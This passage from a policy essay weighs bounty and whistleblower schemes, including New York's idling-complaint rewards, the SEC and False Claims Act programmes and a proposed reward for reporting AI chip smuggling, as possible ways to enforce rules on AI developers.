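The first four figures come from the New York City Mayor's Office (2023) and the last two from the department's annual reports. Complaints rose almost fourteenfold in five years, and the city received another 62,680 between January and late May 2026. The growth probably came from people learning that the city did pay the rewards and how to make a good video. A larger percentage can't explain it, because the 25 per cent share was already in place at the start.

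New Yorkers can also report idling to 311, the city's general complaints line, which pays nothing. It received 10,000 idling complaints in 2023 and 4,960 in 2024. Some people may have switched to the paid channel, but the drop of about 5,000 is much smaller than the rise of almost 42,000 in paid complaints. For an offence that anyone can see from the pavement, a modest reward seems to produce many reports the city would not otherwise get.

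### Fines that companies do not pay

In its *Local Law Air and Noise Reports for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), the department counted 67,848 idling summonses filed in the 2024 calendar year. The penalties came to $34.2 million, of which companies had paid $9.5 million, or 28 per cent. Part of the gap exists because payments arrive long after the offence. But the *Local Law 58 Annual Report Calendar Year 2023* shows a similar pattern, with about $38 million imposed in 2023 alone and about $30 million collected since the programme began in 2018.

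This makes the reward much smaller than it looks. If every dollar paid in 2024 had come from ordinary citizen complaints, the citizens' one-quarter share would have been about $2.4 million, or roughly $19 for each of the 124,330 complaints.

Amazon was the largest debtor. According to Streetsblog NYC's *Amazon Owes Nearly $10M Unpaid Fines for Idling in New York City* (2026), it owed more than $9.8 million on 5,268 violations and had paid $5,400 of that. Two months later, the New York City Mayor's Office announced in *Mamdani Administration Recovers More Than $9 Million in Unpaid Amazon Idling Fines* (2026) that a special effort by the city's debt collectors had recovered most of the money. Amazon was far from judgment-proof, but for a long time nobody made it pay.

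This is some of the best practical evidence for the insurance in Hanson's scheme. An insurer that had guaranteed Amazon's fines would have owed the money on conviction, and the citizens who made the videos wouldn't have had to wait for a mayor to take an interest. But the guarantee wouldn't help before conviction, when much of the delay in New York happens.

Reinvent Albany, a watchdog group, examined 13,837 idling hearings scheduled for one month in the summer of 2026 and found that 2,563 had been moved from an earlier date, as Streetsblog NYC reports in *Watchdog* (2026). Companies can postpone a hearing once without giving a reason, ask for an adjournment on the day, or fail to appear and offer an excuse later. Hearings usually take place at least 15 months after the offence. Go New York Tours, a sightseeing bus operator, had 1,429 violations in postponed hearings and had paid 9.8 per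 cent of what the city said it owed. The tribunal denies that it allows indefinite delay and says that the same rules apply to everyone. An insurer with thousands of these cases would have at least as much reason as a bus company to use every available postponement.

### Whether engines are off

The city counts complaints, summonses and dollars, but none of these measures idling, and complaints could rise whether drivers were idling more or less. The evidence on idling itself is thin. In an opinion piece in Streetsblog NYC (2024), a resident who supports the programme describes a marked but unmeasured fall in idling in one neighbourhood, where bus companies, shipping fleets and an online retailer had changed their habits after repeated fines.

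Rohit Aggarwala, then the city's environmental commissioner, told the council that the deterrent effect was mainly limited to trucks in Manhattan, according to a summary of his testimony on citymeetings.nyc, *CACP's failure to improve air quality in environmental justice communities* (2024). Manhattan accounted for 67 per cent of paid complaints in 2024, compared with 46 per cent of the unpaid idling complaints made to 311. The Bronx accounted for less than 2 per cent of paid complaints and almost 7 per cent of unpaid ones. Because the reward is the same everywhere, citizens go where filming is easy, even if exhaust does more harm elsewhere.

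Some companies responded to the fines with larger changes. Loomis, an armoured-car firm, promised to electrify its fleet in exchange for an exemption from the idling rules, and the city said the complaints had pushed it to do so. Such promises also need enforcement. According to Streetsblog NYC's index of stories on the *Department of Environmental Protection*, the city revoked the exemption of another armoured-car firm, Garda, in March 2026 because it had missed its electrification targets. The index also lists an exemption for Academy, a bus company, as the largest in the department's history, granted after the company ran up more than $500,000 in violations.

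Under a fine-insured bounty, the state would still decide what counts as a violation, so offenders would still have a reason to seek exemptions. An AI developer facing large fines would surely seek them too. Reliable bounties may even increase lobbying, because the developer could no longer count on weak enforcement.

### People who do it for a living

A mid-2021 analysis reported by The Midtown Gazette (2024) found that 20 people had filed 85 per cent of all idling complaints, and that the most active earned six figures a year. *NYC's anti-idling 'bounty hunter' program challenged in federal court* (2026), in the trucking magazine Land Line, cites a newspaper report that one man had made nearly $1 million since 2019.

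Reporting idling rewards practice, so one would expect some people to specialise in it, though truckers complain about the resulting cottage industry. The specialists seem competent, since 95 per cent of the cases that the department brought to the tribunal in 2023 resulted in violations. But the industry says defendants don't have a good chance to answer, which would make that figure weaker evidence.

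The American Bus Association's *Complaint* (2026), filed in federal court in May, alleges that summonses reach bus companies months or years late, when the companies can no longer investigate. The companies also object that city and state vehicles are subject to the same law but pay no penalties. In a similar suit brought by truckers, one plaintiff said that a hearing came 962 days after the alleged violation, according to The Trucker's *TANY leads lawsuit against New York City's idling law*. Late notice is a serious complaint, since a driver is unlikely to remember why an engine was running two years ago. However, some of the delay comes from postponements that the companies request.

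The programme shifted detection to private citizens but left officials to check their complaints. citymeetings.nyc (2025), summarising the commissioner's testimony to the council, reports that citizen complaints took up 65 per cent of inspectors' time in the department's air and noise division and 94 per cent of administrative staff time. Inspectors therefore had less time for dust, noise and the neighbourhoods where few citizens film. Stigler complained that enforcement agencies had no good way to decide how much to enforce, and in New York a few dozen people filming on their phones now make much of that decision.

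The department has responded by requiring better evidence. Since November 2023 the video itself must show the licence plate, and since January 2025 a complaint about idling beside a school or park must show the school or park. According to Streetsblog NYC (2024), a 2024 council bill would have halved the reward and let the department ban people who broke a code of conduct that had not yet been written. Its drafter, James Gennaro, introduced a similar bill in February 2026, *NYC Council Introduction 561* (2026), as listed on intro.nyc. It would change the reward rates and let some offenders fix the problem instead of paying, but it remains in committee. Another council bill would raise the fines, to as much as $6,000 for repeat offences.

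### Price-fixing in the laboratory

Nobody knows what share of violations in New York goes unreported. Experimenters can observe such a share directly by having volunteers play companies that can choose to illegally agree on prices.

In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues had pairs of participants set prices over many rounds. Each earned 100 points a round if they competed and 180 if both charged the best joint price. A pair could choose to discuss prices, which counted as forming a cartel. In the versions with enforcement, a cartel had a 10 per cent chance of detection in each round, with a fine of 200 points for each member. The expected fine was 20 points a round, against a gain of 80. By Becker's condition, official detection alone shouldn't deter a pair who trust each other, so any further deterrence has to come from each partner's fear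 that the other will report.

The researchers compared a version with no enforcement to several that differed in how they treated the informer:

- With ordinary fines, an informer paid the fine like everyone else. Participants formed fewer cartels, but the cartels that did form charged higher prices. Some participants reported a partner who had undercut them even though it cost them a fine, and this threat of revenge helped to keep partners in line.
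- With leniency, a lone informer escaped the fine. Participants formed fewer cartels still, but those that survived were more stable.
- With rewards, a lone informer also collected the partner's fine. Participants reported cartels systematically, and prices finally fell.

In a further version, the researchers denied leniency to the ringleader. That left the number of cartels about the same and raised prices.

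Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007) reached a less encouraging result in *Blowing the Whistle*. Participants in groups of three sold an identical product and played the pricing game once. A group could discuss prices, and after seeing what everyone charged, each member could report the cartel. Cartels were detected only through these reports, and the fine was a percentage of revenue. Leniency led to fewer cartels and lower prices than ordinary fines did. Paying informers out of the fines did no better than leniency alone and, if anything, did worse.

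The two designs differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but some differences probably matter. A cartel that meets only once has no future profits to protect, so there is less collusion for a reward to break up. When the product is identical, the seller with the lowest price also gets all the customers. The other two have no revenue and so no fine to fear, so they can report out of spite even without a reward. If several members can report and divide the fines, each may expect to recover part of her own fine, which makes joining a cartel less risky. This is a version of the self-payment problem in the Arkansas proposal.

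AI companies are more like the repeated game, because colleagues work together for years and a project's value depends on its future. The more optimistic result is therefore more likely to apply to them. But the participants played for points and had no careers to lose. They also played as companies, whereas an engineer who reports her employer gives up a salary rather than a share of the cartel's profit. Most importantly, participants could not report a cartel that didn't exist, and every report led to a fine.

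### Why a bigger fine brings more enforcers

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), Becker and Stigler proposed letting enforcers keep the fines as a way to deal with officials who take bribes. They saw that the state could then let private firms compete for the work.

Landes and Posner replied in 1975 that a higher fine attracts more enforcement when informers are paid out of fines. Suppose an episode of idling does $50 of harm. A city with salaried inspectors can catch one offender in ten and charge $500, or catch one in a hundred and charge $5,000. The expected fine is $50 either way, but the second policy needs far fewer inspectors.

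If citizens keep the whole $5,000 fine, people will give up their jobs to film trucks. If they catch one offender in five, the expected fine is $1,000, or 20 times the $50 harm, and drivers will switch off engines they have good reason to run. The city can bring the expected fine back to $50 by lowering the fine, but it will still have more people filming than the cheapest policy requires.

Paying the informer less than the fine, as Hanson proposes, makes the chance of detection depend less on the fine. New York's 25 per cent share does this only in part, because the reward still rises with the fine. If the council raised the fine for a first offence from $350 to $1,000, the citizen's share would rise from $87.50 to $250 and more people would presumably start filming. To hold the reward steady, the council would have to cut the share to 8.75 per cent. It therefore makes more sense to decide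 the bill to raise fines and the bill to change reward rates together.

Over-enforcement may already be affecting the bus industry. In a survey by the American Bus Association, about 35 per cent of the members who serve New York said they had reduced trips there, and roughly 10 per cent had stopped or nearly stopped. The association was suing the city at the time, and the survey doesn't show how many of those trips had benefits that outweighed the harm from their exhaust.

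### The thief-takers

Eighteenth-century England had no professional police force and relied partly on thief-takers, who caught criminals for money. An Act of 1692 offered £40 for the conviction of a highway robber, which was more than many labourers earned in a year. Some thief-takers collected rewards by inventing or arranging robberies. Joshua Kidden was hanged in 1754 for a robbery that had never taken place, on evidence from a gang led by Stephen MacDaniel. Later that year the gang lured two young men into robbing one of its own members, and a local constable exposed the scheme. Ruth Paley's *Thief-takers in London in the Age of the McDaniel Gang* (1989) describes the thief-takers of this period.

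The thief-takers' rewards came from public funds, and the defendants were usually too poor to pay a fine or hire a lawyer. Hanson wants every defendant to have an insurer, which would have helped Joshua Kidden. Insurers would make it harder to frame people, but they wouldn't remove the incentive to try.

In *Violent Offense Under Bounties & Vouchers*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that through most of history bounty hunters mainly collected evidence and then sued, rather than getting into gunfights as students had imagined. He also lists abuses recorded in a history of English *qui tam* suits. Bounty hunters lied under oath, faked evidence, coerced witnesses, threatened jurors and tempted people into crime. Guilty defendants paid some of them to argue a case badly, because a failed prosecution prevented anyone else from bringing the same charge.

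Hanson responds that the police who replaced them have done all these things too, and that he knows of no evidence that they do so less often. But he also offers no evidence that bounty hunters behave better. He argues that hunters, unlike police, will readily expose one another, but a constable caught the MacDaniel gang, not a rival thief-taker.

He adds that keeping the bounty close to the fine would greatly reduce the harm from private settlements. This is hard to reconcile with his advice elsewhere to keep a large gap between the two, and he doesn't say how a legislature should choose.

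An AI developer could pay a friendly bounty hunter to bring a weak case about a forbidden training run and lose it on purpose, which would protect the developer from a stronger case. A court could guard against this by letting other hunters join a case or reopen it when new evidence appears, but then an innocent developer might face the same accusation indefinitely.

### Rare violations that nobody can film

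A New Yorker who films an idling truck spends a few minutes on it and, if the case fails, can soon film another. Someone investigating an AI developer might spend months on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. Suppose 20 full-time investigators each cost $200,000 a year and together prove one violation in a decade. The bounty would have to be at least $40 million to cover their costs. If nobody broke the law, they would earn nothing and leave, and nobody would be watching the next developer that considered a violation. The state could pay them a retainer, but it would then be running something close to an ordinary inspectorate.

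Employees don't have this problem, because they come across the evidence in the course of their work. For AI, the cartel experiments are therefore the better guide to who might report, and New York's experience to what happens after a report is made. That experience is discouraging, because idling is about as simple as a violation can be, yet checking the cases took up most of the inspectors' time. To check a claim that a company exceeded a limit on training, specialists would have to examine logs that the company controls.

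Delay would also matter more. A training run may last only a few months, so a court as slow as New York's tribunal would reach the case after the model was finished. The fine might still deter the developer if payment was certain, since an insurer would charge for the risk from the start. But a developer willing to pay could keep training while the case was pending. A citizen in New York cannot make a driver turn off the engine, which is tolerable because one truck does little harm in 15 months. A court would need the power to halt a dangerous training run as soon as it saw credible evidence, and neither New York's programme nor the promise of a bounty provides that power.

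## The US securities and fraud reward programmes

Two American programmes already pay employees to report their companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, rewards people whose tips lead to penalties for breaking securities law. The False Claims Act, an 1863 statute against defrauding the federal government, lets informers sue the company themselves. Both programmes pay a share of the money recovered, and neither requires the company to be insured.

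### From a tip to a payment

Congress created the SEC programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), an informer qualifies for an award if she voluntarily provides original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions. The award is 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected.

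"Voluntarily" means the whistleblower comes forward before investigators ask her about the subject. "Original" means the information comes from her own knowledge or analysis, so an outsider who works out a fraud from public accounts can qualify, but forwarding a newspaper article isn't enough. The SEC's staff must also have used what she gave them.

An informer can stay anonymous if a lawyer submits the tip for her, though the SEC must learn who she is before it pays. After receiving a tip, the SEC decides whether to investigate, whom to charge and what settlement to accept, and the informer has no right to pursue the case without it. When a case brings in more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice, and anyone who thinks they contributed has 90 days to claim an award.

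*A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) gives the example of Merrill Lynch, a brokerage owned by Bank of America. After the 2008 financial crisis, Merrill used accounting tricks to withdraw billions of dollars of customers' money for its own trading. If the firm had failed, the customers' reserve account would not have covered their claims. It didn't fail, but insiders told the SEC, and in 2016 Merrill paid a $415 million penalty for a risk that never led to the feared harm. Two years later the SEC awarded three anonymous whistleblowers $83 million in total, or 20 per cent of that sum.

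The SEC presumes that the informer should get the full 30 per cent when the maximum award would be no more than $5 million and she has not taken part in the misconduct, unreasonably delayed reporting it or interfered with her company's own reporting system. In larger cases, the SEC considers how significant the information was and how much she helped the investigators.

The SEC pays awards from a fund built up from violators' penalties, so the money doesn't come out of victims' compensation. But each award is a percentage of what the SEC actually collects. In one case from fiscal 2025, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and saved the staff a great deal of time. The SEC granted an award but paid nothing, because it had not collected anything from the defendants. An insurer's guarantee would have solved this problem, as it would for New York's unpaid idling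 fines.

### Suing in the government's name

Under the False Claims Act, the informer, known as a relator, brings a *qui tam* suit. She files a sealed complaint and gives her evidence to the Justice Department, which investigates and decides whether to take over the case. According to National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025), the relator normally receives 15 to 25 per cent of the proceeds if the government takes the case, and 25 to 30 per cent if it declines and she continues alone and wins. A successful relator also recovers reasonable legal costs from the defendant.

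The Act triples the government's losses and adds a penalty for each false claim (Feldesman, *Trump DOJ Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries in FY2025*, 2026). A contractor that overcharged the government by $10 million would owe $30 million before penalties. The relator would get between $4.5 million and $7.5 million if the government took the case, and between $7.5 million and $9 million if she won it alone.

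Hanson's formula would also give a fine of three times the harm, plus the cost of enforcement, if the authorities caught one fraud in three. But Congress didn't derive the multiple from a detection rate, and it applies the same multiple to frauds that are easy to spot and frauds that are almost undetectable. The relator's share leaves a wide gap between the fine and the bounty, as Hanson wanted.

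The Act also has answers to several problems that Hanson's proposal leaves open:

- When two people know about the same fraud, only the first to file can bring the case.
- A court can reduce the share of a relator who planned and initiated the violation. If she is convicted of a crime for her part in it, she gets nothing.
- Once a relator has filed, she can't withdraw the case in exchange for a secret payment, because dismissal requires the written consent of the court and the Attorney General.

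A company might still pay an employee not to file, but courts generally refuse to enforce a promise not to sue if the government did not know about the allegations. The SEC also forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it. Under rules like these, the laboratory in the Extinction Bounties example would have little reason to offer hush money, because the hunter could take it and file anyway.

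The second rule would also thwart a founder who recruits 50 people to a forbidden project and then reports them all. A legislature could easily copy this rule, but a court would still have to determine who planned the project.

### Tips, awards and recoveries

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) put the SEC's awards since 2012 at more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, a total that appears to run to September 2024. The SEC awarded about $60 million to 48 people in the next fiscal year and $158 million to 65 people in the year after. Those awards would bring the total to around $2.4 billion and 557 recipients, counting anyone who won twice as two people.

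| SEC fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tips received | 18,000 | 24,000 | 27,000 | 26,000 |
| Awards | About $600 million | $255 million | $60 million | $158 million |
| Enforcement actions | 784 | 583 | 456 | 348 |

These figures appear in National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. A few large cases can greatly change a year's total. In 2023, for example, one person received $279 million, almost half of all awards that year. The fall to $60 million is therefore weak evidence that the agency became less generous. In *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, an article for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, Smoak (2026) does see a stingier approach, but also signs that the agency still strongly supports the programme. The SEC refused all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of fiscal year 2026, according to Whistleblower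 Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

The decline in enforcement is more worrying for future informers. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) puts the money ordered in fiscal 2026 at $1.095 billion, compared with $4.9 billion in fiscal 2023. Even if all of the 2026 money came from whistleblowers' cases and the SEC collected it in full, awards at the 30 per cent maximum would total about $330 million. Informers depend on the agency's willingness to bring cases, which can change with its leadership even if the statutory maximum stays the same.

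By contrast, recoveries under the False Claims Act rose. The Justice Department reported more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments in fiscal 2025, the highest annual total in the Act's history. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 *qui tam* suits, up from 979 the year before, and the government opened 401 investigations of its own. Recoveries since 1986, when Congress strengthened the Act, now total more than $85 billion.

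*Qui tam* cases produced $5.34 billion of the 2025 total, according to TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*. The group, which campaigns for whistleblowers, emphasises that $2.29 billion of this came from cases the government had declined to join. That gives some support to Hanson's idea that private parties will win cases officials pass over, but a single unpaid verdict may account for about 70 per cent of the $2.29 billion. TAF Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the overall total includes money the government has not received, such as a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen that was on appeal, and Janssen's was one of the declined cases.

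### Whether rewards expose fraud

The best-known study of who exposes corporate fraud is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, which Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published in 2010. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find who had exposed each one. Employees exposed about 17 per cent, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. The SEC's reward programme didn't exist yet, but healthcare employees could often seek rewards by suing under the False Claims Act, because the government pays so many medical bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 per cent elsewhere.

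The comparison suggests that money matters, but it isn't an experiment, and healthcare staff may also see more of the evidence. A nurse or billing clerk can often tell that a hospital has charged for treatment it didn't give. The study also shows why an employee might need to be paid. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their duties significantly changed.

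Frauds that nobody discovered are missing from such a sample. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later paper by the same three economists, estimates how many there are. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors while regulators and journalists examined them closely. If nearly all of those clients' frauds surfaced, the lower rate of discovery at other companies shows how much normally stays hidden. The paper concludes that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. This is one of the few real estimates of p, the chance of detection, and it happens to fit triple damages fairly well. However, it comes from public companies with outside auditors, and a secret AI project has no equivalent.

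In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos examined whether larger rewards bring better cases or just more of them. They used differences in how favourably federal courts treat relators, which affect the payment relators can expect. Stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits and longer government investigations. The government also joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share ended in settlements. If the extra suits had mostly been opportunistic, both shares should have fallen.

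None of this shows that companies commit less fraud. Jetson Leder-Luis studied that question in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, using several large *qui tam* cases about Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. For each type of treatment or payment at issue, he built a comparison group from other Medicare spending that had followed a similar path before the case, then measured how far spending fell below it afterwards. Settlements of about $1.9 billion were associated with savings of almost $19 billion over five years.

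Most of those savings came from reductions in the extra payments hospitals receive for unusually expensive patients, which some hospitals had inflated by raising their list prices. The government rewrote the formula for these payments in 2003, so the lawsuits probably didn't cause all of the savings. But even a fraction of the estimate would be much larger than the settlements, so the money recovered seems to be a poor measure of what the Act achieves.

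There is less evidence about the SEC programme. Grunewald describes its effect on violations as understudied, but cites research suggesting that it has reduced accounting fraud and insider trading and led companies to strengthen compliance. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies that were already exposed to whistleblower suits under state laws, because state pension funds owned their shares, with companies that were not. The Dodd–Frank programme was a bigger change for the second group, whose estimated likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22 per cent relative to the first.

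All of these frauds leave traces in bills or accounts that researchers can find years later, but nobody has comparable data on skipped safety tests. The studies support the claim that paid insiders come forward more often and that companies respond, but a 12 to 22 per cent reduction would not reassure anyone who thinks a single violation could be catastrophic.

### Twelve thousand tips from two people

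A reward can attract people with nothing useful to report. Two individuals sent about 12,000 of the SEC's 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and the same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. The agency granted awards in only 31 enforcement actions in fiscal 2025. It issued final denials to 275 people and barred five claimants from the programme.

Sorting tips takes staff time, but a useless tip puts little burden on the accused company if an official discards it before anyone opens a case. That is one advantage of the SEC's design over letting every informer sue. The volume of tips may become harder to manage. Whistleblowers' lawyers say that AI is producing a surge of tips, some of which they expect to be compelling cases (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*). An AI safety agency could receive thousands of fluent, technical and mistaken reports, and it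 would have far fewer people able to judge them than the SEC has to judge tips about accounting.

The False Claims Act filters cases differently. A relator needs a lawyer, who is often paid only if the case succeeds and so has reason to turn away weak ones. The court can also make a relator pay the defendant's legal costs if she loses a clearly frivolous case that the government had declined.

Companies also complain that rewards encourage employees to go straight to the government when a manager could have fixed the problem. The SEC doesn't require anyone to report internally first, but it can raise the award of someone who does. If an employee tells her company and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her as having reported to it on the day she told the company. If the company reports itself after her complaint, she can still be paid. Dey and her colleagues found no evidence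 that stronger incentives made whistleblowers less likely to report internally.

However, since a Supreme Court decision in 2018, Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation has covered only people who report to the SEC, so an employee who tells only her manager lacks that protection. Reporting a dangerous training run internally may also give the company time to hide the evidence. An employee who believes that her managers ordered the violation has little reason to consult them.

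Because awards are a percentage of the penalty, an informer might also wait for the penalty to grow. Suppose an engineer could report a fraud now that would lead to a $10 million penalty and earn her 30 per cent, or $3 million. If she waits two years, the penalty will be $30 million. Even if the SEC cut her share to 20 per cent for the delay, she would receive $6 million, so a reduction of this size wouldn't remove the temptation to wait. That temptation is real, since the SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in fiscal 2025.

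Competition between informers does more to discourage waiting, because the engineer may get little or nothing if someone else reports first. In this example, waiting pays only if she thinks the chance of that is below 50 per cent. She therefore has good reason to hurry if the fraud is large and has many witnesses, but not if only three loyal colleagues know about it. For AI, a fixed bounty would remove the reward for waiting, and a percentage that fell each month after the informer learned of the violation would at least reduce it.

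An informer could also help to cause the violation. Staging one with an accomplice loses money when the penalty exceeds the award, but Grunewald accepts that someone could profit by causing an employer to break the rules and pay the whole penalty. He knows of no example in comparable programmes, though the thief-takers of eighteenth-century London did something very similar. The practice has become rare, probably because modern defendants have lawyers and much better records.

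The wait for payment is harder to defend. Merrill's informers received their award two years after the settlement, and the SEC has to investigate and win a case before that wait begins. Grunewald doubts that an insider will risk her career if she then faces a decade of uncertainty. The chance of getting nothing weakens the incentive further. Suppose an AI engineer expects reporting to cost her $3 million in salary and shares, and thinks she has a 10 per cent chance of an award. The award would have to be $30 million to make up for the loss on average. Because awards are capped at 30 per cent of the money collected, the SEC would have to collect at least $100 million.

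### The doctor who appointed herself

A private bounty hunter who sues companies in federal court closely resembles a relator. Courts are now deciding whether the Constitution allows relators to sue, and their reasoning could also apply to a federal fine-insured bounty.

Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, sued her employer and several insurers in 2019. She alleged that they had exaggerated how ill their Medicare patients were to collect larger payments. The government declined to take over the case, and she continued it alone. In September 2024, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, dismissed it. According to National Law Review, Mizelle was the first judge in the country to hold the *qui tam* provisions unconstitutional.

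The judge based her argument on the clause of the Constitution that governs how officers of the United States are appointed. Zafirov had chosen the defendants, legal theories and evidence in a case brought for the government, but no president, department head or court had appointed her. The judge concluded that Zafirov had appointed herself, which the Constitution does not allow.

The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, reversed the decision on 1 September 2026. National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* explains that an officer must occupy a "continuing position" established by law. A relator doesn't hold such a position, because her role lasts only as long as her own case.

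The court left two other arguments for the trial judge, one based on the clause vesting executive power in the president and the other on the president's duty to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. The defendants say a relator exercises executive power without meaningful supervision. According to Mondaq's *FCA At A Crossroads*, they told the appeals court that relators pursue cases as they see fit and can bind the government through the resulting judgments. The government answered that a relator can do nothing on her own authority except file a sealed complaint, and that early American governments routinely used such suits.

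History strongly supports the relators, since the first Congresses passed several *qui tam* laws. But some Supreme Court justices have doubts. Clarence Thomas set out the case against the provisions in a 2023 dissent. Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Hears Oral Argument In Landmark Constitutional Challenge*, written by the defendants' law firm, notes that Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett said the Court should consider the question in an appropriate case. Two Fifth Circuit judges have asked their court to reconsider the issue, and a judge in Ohio has sent it to the Sixth Circuit.

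Lawyers quoted in Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges* expect a petition to the Supreme Court. According to National Law Review, the Court is less likely to take this case because the appeals courts still agree and part of the case has gone back to the trial judge. Zafirov's claim is seven years old, and much of the dispute has been about whether she may bring it.

The remaining arguments are against the independence from officials that Hanson wants bounty hunters to have. The Justice Department can join a *qui tam* suit late and can usually get one dismissed over the relator's objection, and the government cites such powers when it defends relators. A federal bounty law without these powers would be easier to challenge. If the law also imposed punishments as severe as those Hanson would allow, a court might treat the hunters' suits as private criminal prosecutions,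 for which the civil *qui tam* tradition offers less support.

A legislature could avoid most of this risk by following the SEC model, in which only officials bring the case, but it would lose the protection against officials who don't want to bring one. State legislatures have more freedom because these clauses govern the federal executive, though state constitutions may impose their own limits. The Arkansas version of the proposal might therefore be legally safer than a national one, even if companies could escape it more easily by moving.

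### Lies about safety

Both programmes can be used against a developer that lies about safety to people who give it money, but neither makes it illegal to train a dangerous model.

For the SEC, those people are investors. Securities fraud law covers private companies as well as listed ones, so a developer could be liable if it raised money by claiming to have passed safety tests it had failed, provided the claim would matter to a reasonable investor. In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases over exaggerated claims about using AI, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. They paid $400,000 between them. Neither case could have earned an informer an award by itself, because the total was below the $1 million threshold. The agency still lists AI-related disclosures among its concerns, according to Bracewell's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus*.

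Bullock and Arnold describe a harder case. A company's internal evaluation finds that users could get its new model to carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to get around, releases the model, and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether this would be illegal. An employee who reported it to the SEC would have to argue that the company had deceived its investors as well as the public, and she would be risking her career on being right. Some newer laws and bills would protect her from retaliation but would not pay her.

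Under the False Claims Act, the victim is the government as a customer. Ropes & Gray (2026) report that the Justice Department is expanding enforcement in military procurement and cybersecurity compliance. One settlement concerned something close to a false claim about AI safety. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold systems with security flaws to federal agencies while claiming that the systems met cybersecurity standards. The department argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. The former manager who brought the case received $1.9 million.

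A developer that falsely told an agency it had tested a model for dangerous capabilities would be in a similar position. A relator could sue before any accident happened, but would have to prove that the developer knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the statement mattered to the government's decision to pay.

The amount a developer owed would depend on the contract, not on how dangerous the model was. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. Triple damages on a $1 loss would be $3, plus a penalty of between $14,000 and $29,000 for each false claim. Defence contracts worth up to $200 million would expose a developer to far more.

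A developer can also avoid both laws by making no promises about testing, since an informer then has no false statement to report. Larger rewards could therefore make companies more careful about what they publish but not about what they train. A statute requiring developers to test and to disclose the results would prevent this. Congress could then attach an SEC-style reward to that requirement, as a pending bill would do for reports of smuggled AI chips.

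## The bill to reward reports of AI chip smuggling

American law requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces that rule. Under the pending Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (S. 1473 in the Senate and H.R. 6322 in the House), BIS would pay whistleblowers a share of the resulting fines, much as the SEC does for securities fraud.

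### A chip that should not have existed

The research firm TechInsights took apart an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei and found that it appeared to come from the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. US export controls barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. TechInsights told TSMC, which alerted the American authorities, but Grunewald notes that millions of chips had already gone to China by then. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works, puts the total at more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon used to build finished chips. According to IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, Huawei ordered them through front companies and could make over a million AI processors with them.

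BIS found out because an outside company happened to open the right product. The bureau has few ways to find out for itself, because neither it nor the exporters can see where most chips end up. In mid-2025, it had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australasia. It was also reportedly reluctant to fine a company without evidence that the company knew about the violation, which gives sellers a reason to ask few questions. In principle, avoiding questions shouldn't protect them, because export law treats wilful avoidance as knowledge, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The same article reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, conceded under oath in December 2026 that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China.

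Staff at the front companies presumably knew who the real customer was, and someone at TSMC may have had suspicions. Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of more than $1 billion. For a $1 billion penalty, the bill's reward would be between $100 million and $300 million.

TechInsights could not have claimed the money, because the bill pays only individuals. One of its analysts might have qualified by reporting directly to BIS, since the bill accepts a person's own analysis as well as inside knowledge. But the information must be new to BIS, so an analyst who told TSMC first could lose the reward if TSMC reported to BIS before the analyst did.

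### What the Senate passed

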